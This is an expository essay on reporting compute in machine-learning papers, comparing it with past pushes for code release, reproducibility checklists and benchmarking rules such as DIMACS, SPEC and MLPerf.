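Reviewers' time is scarcer than authors'. ACL Rolling Review's *An explanatory letter on the ARR May 2026 cycle* (2026) acknowledges that many people were upset about heavy reviewing loads. CVPR's *2027 Author Guidelines* limit submissions partly because growth in their number has strained the review system. If three reviewers each spent five minutes checking a compute statement for every CVPR 2026 submission, they would spend about 4,000 hours in total, three times as long as authors spend on the mandatory part.

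CVPR avoided this burden by giving the forms to a separate committee and processing them automatically. It told authors not to "flatten" the PDF because that would remove the fields its software reads. But this means nobody who knows the paper well compares the form with the experiments.

Reporting also takes up space in conference papers, which have strict page limits. CVPR's 2027 guidelines require a short statement on the use of language models. The conference rejects papers without one but doesn't count the statement towards the eight-page limit. Organisers could treat a compute statement the same way.

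### What NLP researchers said in 2021

Lee, Puerto and colleagues (2023) provide the most detailed evidence on how researchers feel about compute and peer review, in *Surveying (Dis)Parities and Concerns of Compute Hungry NLP Research*. They belonged to a working group on efficiency in the Association for Computational Linguistics. In July 2021 they emailed the association's members and advertised on Twitter, and they received 312 responses in 17 days. The questionnaire had 19 questions, mostly multiple choice. Students made up 38.5% of respondents, other academics 34.3% and industry researchers 24.7%.

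The 229 people who answered a question about hardware had about 11,200 GPUs in total. Fifteen of them had more than 100 each and together held 85.6% of the GPUs, while 62% had fewer than eight. Lee and colleagues found no evidence that industry as a whole had many more GPUs than academia, because the extreme cases accounted for most of the difference. In the previous year, a lack of resources had prevented 57.4% of respondents from running an experiment that mattered to a project.

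Reviewers sometimes made this worse by requesting experiments that authors could not afford. In the previous three years, 30.1% of respondents had received such a request, and 77 people had received more than one. Of those who received at least one, 65.9% thought the criticism was unjustified, though authors are not neutral judges of that.

The survey also asked whether respondents, as readers, would like authors to justify how they divided their compute budget among experiments. 41% said yes, 35.9% were unsure and about 23% said no. About twice as many, 83.7%, wanted reviewers to justify requests for more experiments. The lukewarm support for asking authors to justify their budgets is weak evidence against disclosure, because stating that a project took 350 GPU-hours is much easier than defending how the team spent them.

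Lee and colleagues warn that the survey sample is not representative. Nobody from Africa replied, and people short of GPUs may have been more inclined to answer. The survey also predates ChatGPT, and language models have since changed the field a great deal.

Later evidence suggests small budgets are still normal. Hao and colleagues found a median of four GPUs in accepted papers on foundation models from 2022 to 2024, though a few huge projects raised the mean to 46. Most projects used between one and eight GPUs throughout that period. Hao and colleagues counted the GPUs used for a paper, while Lee and colleagues asked about the GPUs available to a person, so comparing the two surveys can't show a trend.

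### Can a number count against its author?

A small group may fear that reviewers will see "one GPU" as a sign of weak experiments. In Lee and colleagues' survey, 34.3% of respondents felt that the community would often or always have valued their work more with more compute.

The fear has some basis. mlhonk's *61. CVPR 2026 Recap* (2026), a newsletter by someone who attended the conference, reports that acceptance correlated strongly with the number of GPUs in the compute form data. But reviewers never saw the forms, so the forms can't have caused the correlation. The newsletter's explanation is that teams with more GPUs can try more things until something works. CVPR released its own compute report in October 2026.

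Hao and colleagues could study rejected papers at only one conference, ICLR. Rejected papers there used fewer GPUs on average than accepted ones, but the two distributions were very similar, so guessing a paper's decision from its GPU count would often give the wrong answer.

Disclosure can also protect small groups. Lee and colleagues suggest that reviewers should consider a paper's reported compute budget before they ask for more experiments. If an author has reported using 350 GPU-hours and a reviewer requests experiments that would take 4,000, the author can point out that this is more than ten times the compute used for the whole project. Without a reported figure, the author can only claim to lack the resources, which reviewers cannot check.

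Groups with large budgets face the opposite risk, that readers will call them wasteful. CVPR promised not to penalise heavy compute use. Unless everyone uses the same reporting boundary, a team that includes its failed runs will look more wasteful than one that leaves them out.

Researchers on carbon-heavy grids have the strongest complaint, because they can rarely choose where their electricity comes from. Chiu's comparison of Quebec and Australia shows a 30-fold gap in raw emissions for identical work. Labels can make the problem worse by presenting the emissions figure as a judgement. Mozafari's calculator grades each workload from A to E according to its emissions per unit of work. In the shared-server scenario, the team improves its grade from C to B by moving jobs to hours when the grid is cleaner, without using any less electricity. Mozafari also wants to discourage "grid shopping",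 in which researchers move their work to a cleaner region, but a grade based on emissions rewards it.

Reporting energy first and recalculating carbon for a common reference grid, as Chiu proposes, removes this penalty. It doesn't help a group whose old, inefficient chips use more electricity for the same method. Readers can account for that only if they know which chip the group used.

### Can compute details reveal who wrote the paper?

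Many conferences hide authors' names from reviewers, but some compute details could reveal them. The chest-radiograph paper lists Empire AI, a facility shared by research institutions in New York State, as one of its clusters. In an anonymous submission, that name would narrow the authors down to a handful of institutions.

Reported numbers can also help reviewers identify where an anonymous paper came from, though less obviously. If a paper reports 5 kWh and 0.05 kg of CO₂e, reviewers can calculate a carbon intensity of 10 g per kWh, and few places besides Quebec have electricity that clean. A very large hardware count also narrows the possibilities, since only 2.2% of the researchers in Lee and colleagues' survey had 1,000 or more GPUs, although reviewers could probably guess that the hardware count was large from the size of the model.

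With little effort, authors can avoid most of the risk that reporting compute will reveal their identity during anonymous review. NeurIPS asks whether the machines were an internal cluster or a cloud provider's, which authors can answer without naming the cluster. The type of chip, GPU-hours and energy rarely identify anyone. Authors could leave the region and the carbon figure out of the submission and add them after acceptance, when their names appear anyway.

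Keeping the data in a separate file protects anonymity only if the file stays separate. CVPR collects its form through the same system as the supplementary materials, and the published supplement to a 2026 workshop paper includes a copy of the form. CVPR also invites authors to submit training logs, which are riskier because they can contain user names and file paths, so the organisers supply a tool to anonymise them.

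### Which reliefs work?

Automatic logging addresses the most burdensome part of reporting, which is reconstructing usage after the fact. It works best for GPU-hours, because schedulers already record them. Software inside the training program can also record energy use, but only if it can access the sensors, and it misses any run started without it. Researchers who work on laptops or move between cloud providers benefit least.

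Accepting estimates, as CVPR does, adds no burden for organisers, and authors can't then use a lack of exact figures as an excuse not to report. Mozafari's calculator needs only the GPU type, running time and location. A range such as 260–415 GPU-hours is good enough for planning a replication. But authors who guess have no particular reason to guess high, so organisers should also ask how they made the estimate.

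Keeping the data from reviewers removes the fear of prejudice, but also stops them from using the compute budget to judge whether a request for more experiments is reasonable. A compromise would be to show reviewers the figures after they submit their first scores and before authors reply.

Explaining an opt-out takes authors only a sentence, but opting out is most attractive to those whose figures would be most informative, such as companies with secrets to protect. "No time to gather the records" is a fair reason in the first year of a reporting rule but a poor one in the third, when authors have known since the start of the project that they would need them.

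Chiu proposes phasing in reporting requirements in three stages, which would give research teams advance notice. Projects in Hao and colleagues' survey lasted a median of 123 days and an average of 161, so with four months' notice only about half of all teams could log their work from the beginning. Organisers should therefore announce a new requirement about a year ahead.

### What would a size threshold exempt?

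Raza and colleagues want conferences to expect more reporting from resource-intensive submissions than from light ones. How many authors this would spare depends on the distribution of project sizes, and no conference has published one in GPU-hours. The following distribution is invented for illustration. It covers 1,000 papers, and the most common size is 300 GPU-hours, close to the totals in the three recent papers that reported one.

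| GPU-hours per project | Papers | Combined GPU-hours | Share of papers up to this size | Share of compute up to this size |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 | 250 | 7,500 | 25% | 0.2% |
| 300 | 450 | 135,000 | 70% | 3.6% |
| 3,000 | 240 | 720,000 | 94% | 21% |
| 30,000 | 55 | 1,650,000 | 99.5% | 63% |
| 300,000 | 5 | 1,500,000 | 100% | 100% |

A threshold of 1,000 GPU-hours would exempt 70% of these papers and leave out 3.6% of the compute. A threshold of 10,000 would exempt 94% and leave out about a fifth. The result for the lower threshold doesn't depend much on the largest projects. Removing the five biggest would raise the exempt papers' share of the compute to 5.7%, and adding one more project the size of Olmo 3 would lower it to 1.2%. A threshold therefore works well for estimating total energy or carbon, as long as compute is anywhere near this concentrated.

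A threshold that exempts small papers works badly for a student who wants to repeat a result or compare two methods on a single GPU, because those are mostly the papers the student cares about. Organisers could reasonably excuse small projects from reporting energy and carbon, but excusing them from naming the chip and the running time would save authors very little work and make the papers much less useful to readers.

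Authors also have to know that their total is below the threshold before they can claim an exemption. Many could calculate a maximum instead of checking logs. A team with four GPUs that worked on a paper for 123 days could not have used more than 4 × 123 × 24, or about 11,800 GPU-hours, even with the chips running nonstop. That would be enough to claim an exemption if the threshold were 12,000 GPU-hours, but if it were 1,000, the team would need at least a rough tally of its actual use.

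A reporting threshold of 1,000 GPU-hours is meant to spare poorer groups, but it would burden those with older chips sooner. An H100's peak speed is about eight times that of a V100, so a laboratory using V100s would reach the threshold after doing roughly an eighth of the arithmetic. Organisers could instead set the threshold in hours on a named chip and publish a conversion table for others.

They would also have to define what counts towards the threshold. With a limit of 200 GPU-hours, *Mesh-Free Convolution* would be exempt if only its reported experiments counted, but not if the whole project did. Counting only reported experiments would be easier for authors, but a team could then avoid the rule by leaving most of its work out of the paper.

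## What did the push for code release achieve?

From 2019, machine-learning conferences pressed authors to publish the code behind their experiments, and authors raised objections much like the ones they now raise about reporting compute. About half the papers at the leading conferences now come with code, although most of these conferences never required it. The conferences also seldom checked whether the code worked or whether authors had described it truthfully.

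The push for code release grew out of complaints that researchers could not repeat one another's results. In a 2016 survey by the journal *Nature*, more than 70% of researchers had tried and failed to reproduce someone else's experiment, and more than half had failed to reproduce one of their own. Gundersen and Kjensmo read 400 papers from two AI conferences, AAAI and IJCAI. None gave all the details needed to repeat the work, and each gave only 20–30% of them, according to *Computer Science Conferences Should Require Nonrepudiable Experimental Results* (2026).

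In 2019 Edward Raff reported trying to reimplement 255 machine-learning papers without using their authors' code and succeeding with 63.5% of them. The success rate was 85% when the authors helped and 4% when they did not reply. Pineau, Vincent-Lamarre and colleagues (2020), in *Improving Reproducibility in Machine Learning Research*, caution that authors who knew their results would hold up may have been more willing to help. Pineau and colleagues leave open whether the field has a reproduction problem or a reporting problem.

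### The 2019 NeurIPS programme

Pineau and colleagues report that in 2019 NeurIPS introduced a code policy, required authors to fill in a reproducibility checklist, and invited volunteers to try to reproduce accepted papers. The volunteers, many of them students whose professors had set the challenge as a final project, took on 173 of the 1,427 accepted papers.

The organisers' code policy was to "expect (but not require)" code with accepted papers that presented experiments with a new algorithm. Authors had until the final-version deadline to provide it, so they could wait for acceptance before cleaning up their code.

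| Conference | Policy on code | Papers with code at submission | Papers with code in the final version |
|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS 2018 | Authors may include it | – | Under 50% |
| ICML 2019 | Highly encouraged; counts in the decision | 36% | 67% |
| NeurIPS 2019 | Expected for accepted papers, not required | 40% | 74.4% |

The rise in code release at NeurIPS, from under half of papers to almost three-quarters in a year, is the best-known evidence that a conference can change what authors disclose. But the before-and-after comparison has no control group, so it can't separate the policy's effect from a change in the field's habits. ICML, which had also just adopted an explicit policy but with softer wording, reached 67%, so the firmer NeurIPS wording probably added a few points at most. The rise between submission and final version is also hard to interpret, because the first figure covers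 all submissions and the second only accepted papers.

The figures also rely on authors' own reports. At submission, about 40% said they had provided code, and at least one reviewer confirmed this for 71.5% of those papers. The other claims were not necessarily false, because some reviewers may have missed the code. The reviewers' check did not cover the 74.4% figure.

Reviewers used the code more than the organisers had expected. They reported that code was available in 5,298 cases, that they looked at it in 2,255 and that they found it useful in 1,315. In another 3,881 cases they had no code and wished they did. Pineau and colleagues concluded that a voluntary policy was enough for now, but said they had no conclusive evidence that the programme had improved the papers.

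### Encouraged, but still not required

NeurIPS rewrote the checklist two years later. *Introducing the NeurIPS 2021 Paper Checklist* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2021) explains that the new version added questions on ethics and social impact and was built into the paper template so that authors would see it while they wrote. One question asked whether authors had included the code, data and instructions needed to reproduce their main results. As with the compute question, they could answer no without penalty, for example because the code was proprietary.

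The wording on code has not become stricter since. In its *Code and Data Submission Guidelines*, NeurIPS strongly encourages authors to submit code and calls including it with accepted papers "best practice". The code should ideally run on its own, but authors can explain that it needs special hardware or paid software. Few venues go further, though VLDB, a database conference, requires code. IJCAI does not require it if the paper's description satisfies reviewers.

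Hicsonmez, Samet and Marlet (2026), in *Let's Strengthen Verifiability If We Can't Enforce Reproducibility*, measured how much code researchers now release. They downloaded the papers accepted between 2021 and 2025 at NeurIPS, ICML, CVPR, ICLR (another general machine-learning conference) and ICCV (a computer-vision conference held every two years). A language model picked the link most likely to lead to each paper's code. Their software then tried to copy the repository, the online folder that holds the code, and the language model recorded what was in it. The shares below come from their counts.

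| Conference | Any code, 2021 | Any code, 2024 | Any code, 2025 | Training code, 2024 | Training code, 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| NeurIPS | 38% | 51% | 49% | 47% | 36% |
| ICML | 31% | 44% | 44% | 41% | 39% |
| ICLR | 48% | 53% | 53% | 49% | 47% |
| CVPR | 39% | 46% | 44% | 43% | 39% |
| ICCV (2023 in place of 2024) | 42% | 48% | 41% | 46% | 35% |

Hicsonmez and colleagues describe a marked fall in code sharing at every conference in 2025. Their counts support this for training code, but the release of code of any kind held steady at ICML and ICLR. The difference matters for compute because someone with only the test code can check a finished model's score but can't repeat the training run or time it.

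Most of the apparent fall in the share of NeurIPS papers with code, from 74.4% in 2019 to 49% in 2025, probably comes from how the papers were counted. The 2019 figure counts links to code. In 2021, 66% of NeurIPS papers appeared to link to their authors' code, but only 38% linked to a repository that opened and contained training or test code. If the 2019 links were no better, the share of papers with usable code was already well below 74.4% that year.

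### Did the checklists change behaviour?

Magnusson, Smith and Dodge (2023), in *Reproducibility in NLP*, analysed the checklists for 10,405 papers submitted to four NLP conferences in 2020 and 2021, excluding withdrawn and desk-rejected papers. Authors answered yes to 62.7% of all questions, but only 45.9% said they had linked to their code. If false claims were as common as unconfirmed claims were at NeurIPS 2019, about 33% would actually have linked to it.

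To see whether the checklist had changed what authors reported, Magnusson and colleagues compared these answers with 50 papers from EMNLP 2018 that other researchers had checked by hand. Eight of ten items had become more common. The comparison favours the checklist, because authors assessed their own papers while the 2018 papers were checked independently. The answers hardly changed between conferences over the year of data, so any improvement came early and then stopped.

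Submissions with more yes answers on the checklist were more likely to be accepted, except those with a yes for every item. There were 664 of these, and their acceptance rates were 3 to 10 percentage points below their conference's average. Magnusson and colleagues suspect that some of these authors were clicking through a compulsory form. They take the lower rates as a sign that reviewers judged the paper rather than the checklist.

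Code made the largest difference to reviewers' ratings of a paper's reproducibility. On a scale from 1 to 5, papers with a code link scored 0.30 higher on average than papers without one. The two groups had nearly the same acceptance rate.

Authors who withheld code often withheld compute details as well. Among submissions without code, only 29.8% reported every item on efficiency, such as running time and number of parameters, and 21.2% reported none. Readers of the submissions that reported none could not look up these figures or run the code to measure them.

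### Are the answers true?

Jinnath and Zhao (2026), in *Is the ACL Responsible NLP Checklist a Box-Ticking Exercise?*, collected all 3,214 checklists published for EMNLP 2025's main conference and its second tier, Findings. In the main conference, 45% of the explanations for a "no" answer were blank or at most ten words long. Word count is a crude test, since ten words can be enough to explain that a paper released no data, but the 213 blank explanations are harder to excuse.

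Some checklists also contained contradictory answers. For example, an author might say that the paper used no code, data or models and then answer yes to a question about documenting them. Jinnath and Zhao put the share of such checklists at 6% in their summary but 15.5% in their results. The higher figure matches their count of 281 of the 1,809 main-conference papers. Answers to questions about experiments, including the one on compute, had fewer contradictions and better explanations than most. Jinnath and Zhao did not systematically test whether the sections that authors cited supported a yes, but they found some that did not.

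NeurIPS tried using a language model for that comparison. *Usefulness of LLMs as an Author Checklist Assistant for Scientific Papers* (Goldberg, Ullah and colleagues, 2024) describes the trial. Authors could volunteer to have OpenAI's GPT-4 compare each of their 15 checklist answers with their paper before they submitted it, and they made 234 submissions to the tool. Only 63 people completed the follow-up survey. About 70% of them found the tool useful, and six said they would add details about experiments, data or compute.

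The assistant was much less useful for judging honesty. It flagged at least eight of the 15 answers for improvement for every author, and 12 or more for over half of them, so a warning was weak evidence that an answer was false. Of the 52 people who described problems, 20 complained of inaccuracy. The assistant also became more lenient when Goldberg and colleagues had an AI rewrite the explanations with invented justifications. It read only the text of the paper, as NeurIPS warned when recruiting volunteers, and could not open links to check for code.

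Dong, Zhang and Zheng (2026), in *Author-in-the-loop Agentic Reproducibility Auditing for a Machine Learning Conference*, went further and ran the code. For each of the 36 papers accepted at the STAI-X 2026 conference, the authors listed every figure and table of results, the command that produced it, the expected running time and any part that outsiders could not reproduce. An AI agent then spent up to 30 minutes on each of the 133 results. It produced fresh output for 48 and failed on the other 85.

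The agent judged that 68 of the 85 failures needed no action, for example because authors had already declared that the data were private or the run too long. Human reviewers approved 20 complaints about ten papers, for problems such as missing code, crashes, and programs that did not do what the paper described. The organisers would not publish a paper until its authors had dealt with the complaints about it. All 20 were eventually closed, although some results remained unreproduced.

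More than a quarter of the papers therefore had a problem that a checklist alone would probably have missed, even though their authors knew that someone would run the code. The conference was small, and the rate may differ at a larger one. Checking this way no longer takes much time. In repeat audits of the ten papers with complaints, the agent took a median of 40 minutes per paper.

### Why released code often fails to reproduce a result

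Many links to code do not work. In 2025, 9,819 papers at the four conferences other than NeurIPS had a link that appeared to lead to their code. Hicsonmez and colleagues' software could not copy 24% of the linked repositories, and 22% of those it did copy held neither training nor test code. (NeurIPS had a much higher failure rate, probably because the checklist printed in every NeurIPS paper contains links that the language model could mistake for links to the paper's code.) Some of the failed links led to other people's tools, so the true share of dead links is lower.

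The age of the links explains little of the failure rate. At the same four conferences, links from 2021 failed only 2 to 7 percentage points more often than links from 2025. Most of the broken links were probably broken from the beginning, because the authors either never posted the code or made it private.

Links can also disappear all at once, as happened when the website Papers with Code closed in mid-2025. Launched in 2018, it matched papers to code and kept tables of the best results on each task. Volunteers had contributed many of the entries, and *Standardization of Post-Publication Code Verification is Possible* (López-Moreno, Kim and Dolores-Cuenca, 2026) reports that some of the information is permanently lost.

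Code that is available may still not run. *The State of Open Science in Software Engineering Research* (2026) tested the code and data that accompanied papers at a leading software-engineering conference. Of 20 packages from 2023, ten ran fully, four ran in part and six failed, often despite considerable effort by the researchers. Software engineers should be better than most at packaging programs, so machine-learning code is unlikely to run much more reliably.

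Even code that runs can leave out what a reader needs. Of the NLP submissions that presented new data, 28.9% did not let readers download it. *ReproBridge* (2026) lists other common gaps, such as incompatible versions of supporting software, unclear settings and no explanation of how the program's output becomes the score in the paper. A script can also print the right table by reading saved numbers, without running any experiment.

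In *RECLAIM* (2026), AI agents tried to reproduce the claims of machine-learning papers, succeeding in 73 runs and failing in 299. Many of the failures may reflect the agents' limits, and in some runs the agents had to rebuild the method without the original code. For seven papers, though, the released settings differed from those in the paper, a problem that even skilled readers cannot fix.

Users find some of these faults later. Among 12,686 conference papers with public code, *ReproRepo* (2026) found 1,149 (9%) for which users had reported reproducibility problems, 7,553 problems in all. That share is a minimum, because faults in code that nobody has tried go unreported.

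López-Moreno and colleagues therefore want journals and conference proceedings to accept verification reports after publication. Independent researchers would choose a paper, rerun the authors' code or write their own, and submit the comparison for review. If the verification succeeded, the paper would earn a badge linking to the report. The journal would also link to reports of confirmed failures. Volunteers would have to find the computing time, and large experiments would mostly go unchecked. The proposal is untested and would start with five to ten papers at one journal over six months.

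### Where the parallel with compute holds

Authors used to give much the same reasons for withholding code as they now give for withholding compute figures. Hicsonmez and colleagues reject the excuse that there was no time to tidy the code, arguing that untidy code casts doubt on the results. They also reject the excuse that the developer has left, because they think a team should expect interns to leave. Both replies apply to compute records. A team that can't say how many experiments it ran also can't say how heavily it tuned its method.

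Effort is a weaker objection to reporting compute than it was to releasing code. Preparing months of research code for others to run may take days, while GPU-hours can be reported in a sentence if someone has kept the records. Despite the effort, around half of authors release code.

Secrecy was a serious objection to releasing code, and NeurIPS heard it mainly from industry. Yet in 2019 most accepted papers from industry had code by the final deadline, and industry authors had a higher acceptance rate than academics. Letting them wait until acceptance to release code seems to have helped. Companies have since compromised by releasing the finished model and the code to run it, but not the training code. Readers can therefore use the model but cannot work out how much compute its training took.

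CVPR accepts secrecy as a reason for withholding compute data, just as NeurIPS does for code. Leniency about code left about half of papers without any, though some of those are theoretical and have none to release.

Another objection in 2019 was that releasing code would be pointless for experiments too large for anyone else to repeat. Pineau and colleagues replied that other groups had reproduced even AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go-playing program, and the language model BERT within months. The size of an experiment is a reason to report its compute. The STAI-X agent, for example, relied on the running times that authors reported to decide what it could test in half an hour.

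### Where it breaks down

Anyone can test a claim about code by running the code. Testing a compute figure the same way means repeating the training on the same type of chip, which takes as much compute as the original run. Timing a short stretch of the released code takes less, but the code doesn't record discarded experiments, so nobody can use it to check development compute.

Training logs would close part of the gap. Hicsonmez and colleagues want authors to submit logs for their main experiments, with the FLOP and how busy the GPUs were, so that reviewers can compare them with the paper. Although intended as a check on results, the logs would also document the compute of each logged run. Authors could still leave out failed runs or forge a log. Logs are also rarer than code in at least one field. *Autonomous Research Agents* (2026), a survey of AI systems that carry out research, reports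 that 83% of the systems came with code but only 38% with execution records and the random seeds needed to repeat a run.

Errors in code are also more likely to be found than errors in reported compute, because people who want to build on a method download its code and complain when it fails. They can use the method even if the paper's GPU-hours are wrong, so a wrong figure can go uncorrected for years.

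Researchers also benefit from releasing their code. Others can reuse it and cite the paper, and some researchers refuse to compare their work with papers that have no code. Hicsonmez and colleagues found that papers with code had more than twice as many citations on average. They note that this is only a correlation, and better or better-funded papers may be more likely to come with code. A study that López-Moreno and colleagues cite found that formal evaluation of a paper's code and data generally brought the paper no extra visibility, so the benefit may be smaller than the citation gap suggests.

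Unlike code, a compute figure gives other researchers nothing to build on, and a large one may make its authors look wasteful. In the NLP checklists, submissions whose authors said they had reported running time had an acceptance rate 4.3 percentage points above average, the largest advantage for any item. Careful authors may do better whatever they report, but there is no sign that reviewers punished authors for reporting running time. Even so, if encouragement persuades only about half of authors to release code, which brings them readers, it will probably persuade fewer to add up the compute used in their failed runs.

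## How did benchmarking make running times comparable?

Code release is a useful precedent for the objections about effort and secrecy, but running time is a closer parallel for comparability. Algorithm researchers have long published their programs' running times, which depend on the machine, the compiler (the software that translates source code into processor instructions) and the programmer as well as the algorithm. Johnson's 2008 slides, *Comparability*, give times for one program that plans a short route through 10,000 cities. It took about an hour on a machine from 1984 and 0.57 seconds on one from 2008, a speedup of more than 6,000 times with no change in the method.

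### What the early guidelines asked authors to state

Crowder, Dembo and Mulvey (1979), in *On Reporting Computational Experiments with Mathematical Software*, pointed out that many papers ranked programs by experiment, although there were no standards for running the experiments or presenting the results. They listed points for authors and reviewers to consider. Lustig and Saltzman, in *MPS Guidelines for Reporting Results of Computational Experiments*, write that the Mathematical Programming Society based its guidelines on that list and drafted a revision after various claims about Karmarkar's algorithm, an optimisation method from the 1980s. The final version, by Nash, Jackson and colleagues (1991), gave authors, editors and referees three principles but no step-by-step procedure. Barr, Golden and colleagues (1995), in *Designing and Reporting on Computational Experiments with Heuristic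 Methods*, asked for full disclosure of the experimental conditions.

Johnson (2002) gave more specific advice in *A Theoretician's Guide to the Experimental Analysis of Algorithms*. He called running time "inherently irreproducible", because it will always differ on another researcher's machine, and concluded that authors should report the processor speed, operating system, language and compiler as well as the machine's model name. If authors adjust a method's settings for each problem, they should count the time spent adjusting. If they report the best of many runs, they should report the time for all the runs.

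Johnson also listed the excuses he had seen for leaving out running times, such as that the paper was about something else. He replied that readers who want to repeat the work need to know how much computation it will take, the argument *Please Report Your Compute* made two decades later. He suspected that researchers usually left the times out because recording them took a little extra effort, or because their code was slow and this might cast doubt on the results.

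Bailey (1991), then at NASA's Ames Research Center, made similar points as satire. Parallel computers, which split a job among many processors, often struggled then to match the best conventional supercomputers. *Twelve Ways to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results* advised researchers on how to hide this. Several of its tricks have counterparts in compute reporting.

| Bailey's advice to the dishonest author | What an honest author would state | Counterpart in compute reporting |
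|---|---|---|
| Quote 32-bit speeds and compare them with other people's 64-bit speeds | The number format | Using a chip's peak speed for a shorter format than the run used |
| Time the fast inner part of a program and present it as the whole | What the timing covers | Presenting the final run as the cost of the project |
| Pad the count of arithmetic operations | How the authors counted | Counting a multiplication plus an addition as one operation or two |
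| Leave the rival's code untuned | The tuning on both sides | Comparing methods with unequal tuning budgets |
| Project results from a small machine to a full one | Which figures are measurements | Multiplying rated power by time and calling the result measured |

Bailey (2009), in *Misleading Performance Claims in Parallel Computations*, gives a real example from a peer-reviewed paper whose graph appeared to show a parallel machine far ahead of a conventional one. For the smallest problem, the parallel machine had taken 8 minutes 18 seconds and the conventional one 16 seconds. The parallel machine was faster only on the largest problem, where the conventional machine's time was extrapolated from a smaller run of unoptimised code. Bailey proposed that authors stop mixing estimates and measurements in one table, and state the hardware, software, number format, extent of tuning and basis for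 every timing.

Guidance alone changed habits slowly. In 2002 Johnson thought that reproducibility was perhaps the most violated of his ten principles. In 2024 *How NOT to Fool the Masses When Giving Performance Results* still warned researchers, now in quantum computing, against reporting optimised results without the time spent on tuning.

### Calibration: one program for every machine

DIMACS, a research centre for discrete mathematics and computer science, organised challenges in which groups tested their programs on shared problems. The groups used different computers, so for the 1993 challenge the organisers distributed a small program called dfmax. It looks for the largest clique in a network, meaning the largest set of points that all link to one another. Trick (1993) asked entrants to run it on five random networks and proposed using the time on the largest as a "machine multiplier".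 Entrants working on quite different problems were to use the same program, for the sake of simplicity. A researcher could then convert somebody else's published time:

estimated time on my machine = published time × (dfmax time on my machine ÷ dfmax time on theirs)

In *Exact Algorithms for Maximum Clique*, Prosser (2012) tested whether this was safe. Two of the machines had 2.4 GHz Intel Xeon processors, one old and one newer. On the largest network, dfmax took 13.56 seconds on the old machine and 5.58 on the new one, so times from the old machine are multiplied by 0.41 to estimate times on the new one. The table applies this multiplier to the total time each of four clique programs took on its test problems.

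| Program | Time on old machine | Estimate for new machine | Actual time on new machine | Error of the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| dfmax | 37 s | 15 s | 15 s | 4% too high |
| Cliquer | 44 s | 18 s | 28 s | 34% too low |
| BBMC | 3,938 s | 1,614 s | 539 s | 3 times too high |
| MCSa | 9,034 s | 3,704 s | 1,098 s | 3.4 times too high |

The multiplier works for dfmax but fails for everything else. Even without the one problem that accounts for 81% of MCSa's time on the old machine, the estimate is still 1.8 times too high. If a researcher with the new machine wrote a competitor to BBMC that took 800 seconds, it would look twice as fast as BBMC, whose scaled time is 1,614 seconds, but BBMC would actually have finished in 539 seconds on that machine.

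Several things probably caused the errors. The new machine had 24 times as much cache, the small, fast memory next to the processor. Prosser also wrote BBMC and MCSa in Java and ran them on different versions of Java, while dfmax is a C program. BBMC was twice as fast as MCSa on the new Xeon but a third slower on a third machine, which had a low-power Atom processor. Multiplying both running times by the same number can't correct for that, because it never changes which is smaller.

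Authors had nevertheless been scaling each other's running times for years. Prosser (2014), in *Empirical Algorithmics*, lists seven papers that included rescaled times, and several of those times came from papers on the same list.

The organisers of a later DIMACS challenge, on the travelling salesman problem (finding the shortest route through a set of cities), used a better method. Johnson and McGeoch (2007), in *Experimental Analysis of Heuristics for the STSP*, explain that the relative speed of two machines changes with the size of the problem, so no single multiplier is enough. The organisers had entrants run a benchmark program on problems from 1,000 to 10 million cities and calculated a separate multiplier for each size. Running everyone's code on one machine would have avoided the conversion but excluded groups unwilling to share their code.

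DIMACS's *Ratios of Predicted Time on 500 Mhz Alpha to Actual Time* compares the converted times with real ones. Most estimates were within 50%, and a few were off by slightly more than a factor of two. The errors were systematic. For one well-known method, the conversion went from overestimating the time by almost half at 10,000 cities to underestimating it by 43% at about 316,000. DIMACS therefore warned that a twofold difference between programs run on different machines may mean nothing. Johnson and McGeoch set a stricter standard for comparing methods rather than particular programs. Programmers differ so much in how well they tune their code that only differences of around tenfold, or clearly different growth rates, support a firm conclusion.

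Converting GPU-hours from one chip to another by peak speed is a cruder version of scaling by dfmax times, because peak speed isn't measured by running a similar job. Authors could do better by timing a short, standard training job on their own machines and publishing the result with their GPU-hours. Readers should still expect an error of the size DIMACS found. That is accurate enough for planning a replication, but not for deciding whether a method that used 600 kWh on one chip is more efficient than one that used 750 kWh on another.

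### Run rules: base and peak

The Standard Performance Evaluation Corporation (SPEC) publishes tests that computer makers use to advertise their processors. Its current test, SPEC CPU 2026, consists of 52 programs in four suites. Testers supply the machine and the compiler, but they must use SPEC's source code almost unchanged. They run each program three times and report the median time, or twice and report the slower time.

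SPEC lets testers choose the machine, so it requires them to describe every condition that affects performance, including the hardware, software and tuning options. Someone else should be able to buy the same components, repeat the test and get nearly the same result, so SPEC bans prototype parts and experimental compilers.

Tuning creates a further problem, because a specialist can spend weeks finding the best compiler options for each program and few customers will ever do so. SPEC handles this with two kinds of result. For a base result, testers must compile all the programs in a suite with one common set of options. For a peak result, they may choose options for each program separately. Suppose a suite had only two programs:

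| Compiler options | Program 1 | Program 2 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Set X | 100 s | 200 s | 300 s |
| Set Y | 130 s | 150 s | 280 s |
| Best set for each program | 100 s | 150 s | 250 s |

SPEC's real scoring is more complicated, but if the score were the total time, the base result would be 280 seconds and the peak result 250. Testers must publish the base result and may also publish the peak result. A machine-learning paper could similarly report one score with the same hyperparameters on every dataset and another after tuning them on each.

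SPEC also bans "benchmark specials", optimisations that help only its own programs. A tester can defend a suspicious optimisation by showing that it speeds up some independent, real-world program by more than 1.75%, comparing medians of ten runs. The length of these rules suggests that companies have tried hard to get around earlier ones.

SPEC's rules still leave gaps. *Achieving Consistent and Comparable CPU Evaluation Outcomes* (2024) objects that SPEC lets testers choose the compiler, operating system and memory, so two scores can differ for reasons unrelated to the processors. SPEC also has no independent auditors. It reviews results before publishing them on its website, but testers may publish elsewhere without review. It relies partly on anyone being able to repeat the test, which is seldom possible with a large training run.

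### Fixed targets: time to a set quality

MLPerf Training is a benchmark for machine-learning systems from the industry consortium MLCommons. According to its *Benchmark Suite Results*, the benchmark measures how long a system takes to train a given model on a given dataset to a set quality. The fixed quality target addresses Dehghani and colleagues' concern about settings that trade final accuracy for speed.

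Training involves chance, so the same job can take longer on one run than on another. MLPerf submitters therefore run each test several times, drop the fastest and slowest runs and average the rest. If five runs took 9.6, 10.0, 10.1, 10.3 and 11.5 minutes, the result would be 10.1. A run can also reach the target in unusually few epochs, or passes over the data. If the reference code needs ten epochs with the same settings and a submitted run needs nine, MLCommons scales the run's time up to ten epochs. Even after these adjustments, MLCommons estimates an uncertainty of roughly 2.5% for image tasks and 5% for the others. Most papers report figures for a single run, without these corrections.

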